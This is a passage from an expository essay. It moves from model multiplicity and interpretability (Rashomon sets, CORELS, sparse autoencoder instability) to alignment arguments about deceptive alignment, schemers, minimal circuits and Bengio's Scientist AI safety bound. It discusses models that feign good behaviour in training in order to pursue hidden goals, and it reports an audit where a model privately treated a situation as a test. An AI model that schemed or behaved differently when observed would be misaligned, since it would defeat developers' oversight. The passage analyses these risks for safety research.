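½·(mean squared error) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

With λ = 0.01, the only solution gives each test a weight of 0.4, and the objective is 0.18. Weights of 0.8 and 0, in either order, give 0.1832. The three objectives are within 2% of one another, but a doctor who wanted to know which test matters would conclude from one model that both matter equally, from another that only the first does, and from the third that only the second does.

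All the models in a class whose performance is within some margin of the best make up the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For ridge regression the set has a simple shape. Moving the weights by d from the optimum raises the objective by exactly ½dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the models within a margin ε form an ellipsoid. Within it, weight j can lie anywhere up to

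√(2ε(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

from its optimal value, and the prediction for an input x can differ from the optimal model's by up to √(2ε·xᵀH⁻¹x).

With ε = 0.0032 in the blood-test example, near-optimal models predict an outcome between 0.72 and 0.88 for a patient who is one standard deviation above average on both tests. If a hospital treats everyone with a prediction above 0.8, some of these models would have the patient treated and others would not. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. For a patient one standard deviation above average on one test and one below on the other, the prediction ranges from −0.8 to 0.8. Such results would be extraordinarily rare in the training data, but a faulty instrument could produce many of them.

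Convexity makes it easier to measure how much a weight can vary among near-optimal models. These models form the Rashomon set, which is convex when the objective is convex, so finding a weight's lowest and highest values within it is a convex problem that can be solved reliably. With a deep network, an analyst can retrain from several seeds and compare the results, but this doesn't guarantee finding the extremes.

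Rudin sees the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data almost equally well, mainly as an opportunity to find a simple model. If the set contains many different models, at least one of them is probably simple. That would explain why readable models so often match complex ones, though Rudin presents it as a hypothesis about typical datasets, not a theorem about all of them. However, the reasons for a prediction might be different in another model that is equally accurate, so a readable model is only one account of the data.

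### Readable and provably optimal without convexity

The models Rudin favours most are non-convex. CORELS, an algorithm Rudin helped develop, produces lists of if-then rules. On data from Broward County in Florida, it found a list that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS.

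CORELS minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ·(number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. For decision trees, the same objective penalizes the number of leaves instead of the number of rules. Convexity isn't defined for rule lists or trees, because no list or tree lies halfway between two others. The objective also counts errors directly instead of using a convex surrogate loss.

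A search can nevertheless prove that it has found the best list without trying every one. A list of k rules has an objective of at least λk, so once the search has found a list with an objective of 0.35, it can skip every list with 35 or more rules. Later rules apply only to people the earlier ones did not cover, so they cannot correct the earlier rules' mistakes. If the mistakes of the first few rules already make the objective too high, the search can discard every list that begins with those rules. With more elaborate bounds of this kind, CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute. The five-term points system for released prisoners came from a similar search over whole-number weights between −10 and 10.

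These problems are hard in the worst case, so a search on a larger dataset may not finish. Several lists can also tie for the best objective value, so proving that a list is optimal does not prove that it is the only optimal one.

Finding a true optimum still matters for interpretation. When an older tree-building method, which adds one split at a time, produces a poor tree, the analyst can't tell whether small trees can't do the task well or the method missed a good one. A proof of optimality rules out the second possibility, as it does for a linear probe that fits badly. Convex training is a convenient way to get this proof, but an exhaustive search can also provide it.

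### Explaining deep networks after training

When no readable model is accurate enough, researchers can instead train a deep network and then try to explain it. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reproduce another network's activations. Its hidden layer has many more units than the activation vector has entries, but only a few are active at a time. Each unit stands for a feature, such as adverbs of frequency, and adds its own direction to the reconstruction. Many researchers hoped that these would be the features the original network uses.

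Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn the same features when only the random seed changes. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, so the order of the features didn't matter. A feature counted as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared. For smaller SAEs trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 42% were shared. Across nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

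Some of the features that failed to recur were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, yet the second SAE had no matching feature. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex training objective and its many local optima.

Later work is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because the study used a different language model and a looser matching rule, which compared only outgoing weights and let several features share a partner. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. With more training,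 the unstable share fell but levelled off at around 8%.

Removing the unstable features also harmed the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Although individual unstable features rarely recurred, together they covered much the same subspace in every run.

This suggests that non-convexity is only part of the explanation. If the data support several sets of axes equally well, a method with a single optimum would have to select one by some convention, as ridge regression does when it divides weight between two correlated tests. Fixing the seed would also make the features reproducible without making them less arbitrary. An older type of SAE, which uses a lasso-like penalty, had almost no unstable features in these experiments, even though its training is also non-convex. It captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the standard type.

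Plausible descriptions are weak evidence that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable across seeds, but automatically written descriptions of them could still score highly.

Some leading teams have meanwhile given up the goal of a complete explanation. Anthropic's team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and other work is more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and investigators need to know why models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in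 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One method that fits the new aim translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, so the researchers checked such findings with independent methods. Lindsey considers such tools useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

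Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that they should study neurons directly instead of training SAEs to replace them. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Cammarata acknowledges that this figure depends on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to also doesn't explain how millions of them combine to produce an answer. But if the finding holds up, a network trained without a guarantee of a global optimum could have parts that are easier to interpret than the coefficients of a kernel model with a unique solution.

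## Alignment arguments about a unique optimum

Two models can score equally well in training but behave differently in use. This is much of the reason a single optimum appeals to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Cotra contrasts linear regression, which has a formula for its weights, with deep learning, which searches among many programs that can reach the same low loss. A unique optimum determines which model training should return, but that model may still behave in ways nobody wants.

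### Equal scores, different behaviour

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, takes an example from Cotra. A classifier trains on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with their colours swapped. Colour and shape predict the training labels equally well, but networks consistently classify by colour.

The same ambiguity arises in a convex model. If colour and shape are each coded as +1 or −1, ridge regression gives them equal weights, so their contributions cancel on the swapped objects and the score is zero. If colour is coded as +3 or −3 instead, it contributes nine times as much as shape to every score, so colour determines the prediction. The optimum is unique in both versions, but it depends on how someone chose to scale the features.

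Hubinger worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well in training so that it can pursue some goal later. Cotra compares the developer to a child who has inherited a company and must hire someone to run it. The candidates include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want the child to be pleased with them; and schemers, who want control of the company for their own purposes. A saint and a competent schemer behave identically at the interview, so the child can't tell them apart by watching more closely.

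A single optimum would remove the uncertainty about which model training produces, provided that training reaches it. It would make people safer only if the optimum is also a model they want. Convex training on fixed features removes the uncertainty but doesn't guarantee a model people want. A ridge regression on twenty blood tests won't scheme because it can't represent a plan, not because its optimum is unique. Without the ridge penalty, it could have infinitely many optima and still couldn't scheme.

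### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can produce models that generalise differently, and what a network learns early affects the final model. When it is low, similar training runs reach essentially the same solution. Exact training of a single-optimum model is the extreme case of low path dependence.

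Hubinger cites evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised in completely different ways, and repeated runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) often succeed or fail by chance. The differences between random seeds described in the section on guarantees also suggest high path dependence. Evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic performs poorly on new problems for a long time and then switches to an exact algorithm. Mingard and colleagues also found that the probability of gradient descent finding a particular function was similar to the probability that randomly drawn weights compute it, given that they fit the data. This suggests that the route gradient descent takes matters little. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly towards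 low path dependence.

A reader replying to the path-dependence post argues that the degree of path dependence probably differs between training processes. The reader adds that low path dependence is hard to demonstrate because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically every input.

Low and high path dependence each have safety advantages. Low path dependence would make models from different laboratories more alike, so a training recipe that worked once would probably work again. But it would make checks halfway through training less reliable. In one scenario from the post, a component that emerges late in training destroys a safety property that had looked stable until then. With high path dependence, an early check or correction is more likely to hold for the finished model.

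### Why the simplest solution could be deceptive

Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning, and makes the case separately for high and low path dependence. Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough that a model can't score well without understanding what the developers want. With less variety, a model can learn a shortcut. For example, an agent trained to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the screen learned to go right instead. Moving the coin around during training fixes this, and Hubinger expects enough variation to remove such shortcuts in general.

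Several kinds of model would still perform perfectly. Hubinger illustrates them with Buck Shlegeris's analogy of people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about doing whatever it says, so he studies it to learn what that is. Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is the prudent bet, represents the deceptive model because he follows the Bible for what he stands to gain.

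If path dependence is high, the kind of model that training produces depends on how training could reach each kind. Gradient descent favours routes on which every change brings a large improvement, and it is less likely to complete a route that requires many changes.

If path dependence is low, training finds the simplest model that performs well, regardless of the path it takes. A model like Jesus has to contain a full description of the right values, while a model like Luther needs an accurate pointer to them. A deceptive model, like Pascal, needs only a long-term goal, and almost any will do, because getting through training helps to achieve nearly all of them. The simplest deceptive model can therefore have the simplest possible goal. If this argument is right, reliable convergence to one solution increases the danger, because every run would produce a deceptive model.

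Counting arguments predict what training will find from how many goals are compatible with good performance. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) disputes them, as does the essay that inspired it, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The essay points out that far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, yet networks do generalise. This is a good objection to counting, but Hubinger's argument about simplicity requires only one simple deceptive model. The remaining disagreement is about whether the simplest good solution to a complex task has a long-term goal at all, and neither side has settled this. Deception also takes extra computation, so a preference for fast programs might favour honest ones.

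### The smallest circuit for a task

In 2018, Paul Christiano made that hope precise by asking whether minimal circuits are always free of deception. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates, and the minimal circuit for a task is the smallest one that performs well enough. His reasoning was that a schemer needs gates to keep checking whether training is over, so removing the check would give a smaller circuit that does equally well in training.

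Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that they may not be. The argument has three premises:

1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well on average searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Merging the tasks into one leaves the smallest circuit unchanged.

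The merged task therefore has a minimal circuit that behaves deceptively on some inputs. The third premise holds by construction. The merged task draws one of the original tasks at random and runs it unchanged, so a circuit's expected score on the merged task equals its average score across the original tasks.

Tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples" support the first premise. People solve such tasks with machine learning, and a small circuit might have to do the same. The circuit's size limits its search procedure, but that procedure need not look for the smallest policy. The minimality that was supposed to keep the outer circuit honest therefore doesn't carry over to the policy it finds.

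Most of the replies concern this first premise. One is that the circuit wouldn't need to learn a policy, because it could have the policy built in. People use machine learning because they can't write the answer down directly, but a minimal circuit is the smallest of all possible circuits for the task, including those nobody could have designed. If minimality removes the computation spent on deception, it should also remove the computation spent on search.

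In the same reply, the critic suggests that the circuit could be a lookup table. Hubinger answers that a table grows with the number of problems, but a learning procedure does not. Suppose a problem consists of twenty labelled examples of ten bits each, with one-bit labels, and a new ten-bit input to classify. Each problem then has 230 bits, so a complete table would need about 10⁶⁹ rows. Hubinger's own example is minimizing an arbitrary convex function, where it is hard to imagine a circuit doing much better than something like gradient descent. The critic accepts that tables do worse on large sets of problems, but still expects a collection of good heuristics to beat a general search.

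Another reply notes that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. It doesn't require the circuit to search either. The proof shows that if a minimal circuit for a set of tasks can have some property on one of them, so can a minimal circuit for a single task. Hubinger agrees that the result is more general and says that he discusses search to make the premises plausible. The case for deceptive minimal circuits therefore depends on the first two premises, and Hubinger's post doesn't prove either.

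Even so, the argument is a useful warning that the optimum under a size penalty may still contain superfluous parts, including hidden motives. The penalty applies to the circuit as a whole and may leave the policy inside it unconstrained.

### When the optimum itself is bad

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, points out more generally that the optimum of the objective used in training (the outer objective) can itself be bad, as it was for the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness.

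Next-word prediction, for example, has a unique optimum because cross-entropy is strictly convex in the predicted probabilities. Over a given distribution of text, exactly one set of predictions minimises the expected loss, and those predictions match how often people write each word. If 30% of programmers make a certain mistake at a certain point in a program, the ideal predictor gives that mistake a probability of 30%, and a system that samples from its predictions makes the mistake 30% of the time. Hubinger describes the same behaviour in language models, which reproduce common bugs even when they could write the correct code. This is a kind of dishonesty that involves neither scheming nor a failure to reach the optimum.

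### Scientist AI and its target

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, an attempt to find an objective whose optimum people would want. The core of Scientist AI is a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require the training objective J to satisfy

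J(P) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every predictor Q other than P,

where P is the Bayesian posterior. The posterior starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible causal model of the world and favours those with short descriptions. It then reweights the models by how well they explain the training data.

The optimum is therefore unique as a function, meaning that any predictor that answers even one permitted query differently has a higher J. The weights are not unique, because hidden units can be swapped without changing the function. The average squared difference from P would be a suitable J if every query had positive weight in the average, and it is strictly convex in the predictions. But computing P exactly is intractable, so nobody can evaluate this J directly. The paper states the conditions J must satisfy but does not specify a concrete J.

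To keep the predictor from imitating people, developers first convert the training text into records of who said what. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example that "the Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. Developers enter only measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts. The truth of a recorded claim is a hidden variable, and the network has to assign it a probability.

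Suppose a compound has a 10% prior probability of being toxic, and a website labels 80% of toxic compounds and 20% of harmless ones as toxic. If the website labels this compound toxic, the posterior probability that it is toxic is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, but a model that imitated the website would still label it toxic.

Training must also satisfy consequence invariance, which forbids rewarding a predictor for what happens after people receive its predictions. The dataset stays fixed during training, and developers may not choose between versions of the network based on their effects in the world. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of actions, including those of its own answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared it to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people react to it sensibly.

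### The safety bound

Even if the posterior is harmless, training might stop at a dangerous predictor before reaching it. The central theorem of Bengio and colleagues addresses this possibility.

A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the harm under the posterior P by more than a chosen limit.

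Next, sort all predictors into narrow bands by their value of J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, as they are before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The dangerous share of each band starts at R or less and grows by a factor of at most C, so it never exceeds CR. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed CR either.

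If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is 10¹² instead, the bound is 1, which holds for any probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently compute either number directly, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small.

They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that damages a hundred users over a hundred critical turns each. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

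Independence is a poor approximation for a neural network, because all its answers come from the same weights. The guardrail compares two risk estimates, one with the answer released and one without. If a network's estimate doesn't depend on whether the answer is released, the increase is always zero, and the guardrail lets every answer through at any positive threshold. If the chatbot tends to harm users, that one fault produces all 10,000 mistakes. This fault is probably common among untrained networks, which would make R large in the bands where those networks fall. An appendix to the paper gives a version of the bound that treats each band separately, which helps if networks with the fault occur only at high values of J.

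The argument for a small C is that training receives no signal about consequences, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if the features it does respond to happen to correlate with danger. The theorem assumes that C is finite but doesn't derive its size.

Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. This is also a counting argument, but it points in the opposite direction from the one about deceptive goals. The argument for deception counts goals that are compatible with good behaviour, while Bengio counts patterns of answers among random networks. Both counts can be right, since a single simple goal could generate thousands of coordinated answers. If training favours simple programs, a pattern that is extremely rare among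 random networks could be much less rare among trained ones, and C would be large. Bengio and colleagues reply that J penalises any such pattern because it departs from the posterior. How much protection this gives depends on how close training comes to the optimum.

### Does training reach the posterior?

Gradient descent may not find J's unique minimum, because J is a function of a deep network's weights and has none of the guarantees of a convex problem. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the share of queries on which the predictor differs noticeably from P shrinks to zero. From this they prove that confident mistakes become vanishingly rare. If the posterior itself is also safe behind the guardrail, the whole system is safe in the limit, without any bound on C.

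Real training stops after a finite amount of computation, so the paper uses safety margins. If the predictor is within 0.02 of the posterior, a reported risk below 3% guarantees a posterior risk below 5%. But nobody yet knows how to calculate the error for a given amount of computation, and the paper leaves this problem to future work. In ridge regression, by contrast, the gradient gives an upper limit on the distance to the optimum.

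A low average loss also permits large errors on rare queries. If J were the average squared difference from the posterior, a value of one in a million would still allow the network to be completely wrong on one query in a million. Such errors may be rare in ordinary use, but an attacker can look for them. A network could also answer honestly on queries sampled in training and dishonestly on others, with almost no increase in training loss. This is the original worry about deception in another form. To reduce this risk, the paper requires training to give substantial weight to queries about harm.

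The method also does not guarantee access to everything the network represents. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true instead of what people would say. Scientist AI has to explain its predictions in ordinary-language statements that an auditor can read and question. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may contain information that never appears in those statements.

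In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says that the guarantees require training from scratch and would never amount to certainty. Early versions will probably start from existing language models, for which the mathematics doesn't hold. Wiblin, the interviewer, says critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and fear that it may arrive too late to matter.

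### Is the posterior what people want?

The posterior is unique only for a given prior and dataset. In the compound example, raising the prior probability of toxicity from 10% to 50% raises the posterior from 31% to 80%. Two developers who choose different priors each get a unique optimum, but the two optima differ. More data usually reduce the difference, provided that the data are relevant to the question.

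The paper's realisability assumption is that at least one of the causal models under consideration is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend it by allowing any model that people can express in language, mathematics or code, but a system with limited computing power can examine only a small part of that very wide class. If the correct model is missing, the posterior concentrates on the wrong models that fit the data best, much as least squares fitted a straight line to y = x². The safety theorem wouldn't reveal the error, because it measures harm using the posterior's own estimates. If the data contain no information about a hazard, the predictor and the guardrail can't detect it, and the definition of a dangerous predictor doesn't account for it.

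The preference for short descriptions also makes Hubinger's argument about simplicity relevant again. If each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability, then of two models that explain the past equally well, one that is ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight. If the shorter one describes the world as the work of a hidden schemer who will act later, it dominates the posterior. Bengio and colleagues expect such models to have little weight under a broad prior. They add that a posterior that gave a schemer substantial weight would also predict the schemer's harms, which would make the guardrail more cautious. Their expectation about the prior is a conjecture, but their second point is persuasive for harms that the model predicts openly.

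*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that observations alone can't always identify the correct causal model, so a system that never acts can't learn how the world works. A reply points out that causes usually come before their effects, and that what people write about causes is usually right. Records of past experiments also help. Where the data leave two causal models equally likely, the posterior averages their predictions. If one model gives a patient a 90% chance of recovery with a drug and the other gives 50%, the posterior gives 70%, which correctly summarizes the uncertainty even though neither model predicts it.

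Even when the posterior is unique, there can be more than one accurate forecast to publish. Suppose a bank run has a 10% chance of happening if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance if the forecast is above it. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate. The posterior correctly describes what would follow from publishing each one, but it doesn't determine which to publish. In the design, the software around the predictor makes this choice by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues describe accurately predicting the effects of publishing a forecast as an open problem.

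People can also turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal and then carrying out the best one. Bengio plans to build agents this way. In a similar example from the forum post, a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The guardrail could reject that answer if it predicted harm, but Bengio and colleagues leave it to people to specify which harms count. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor.
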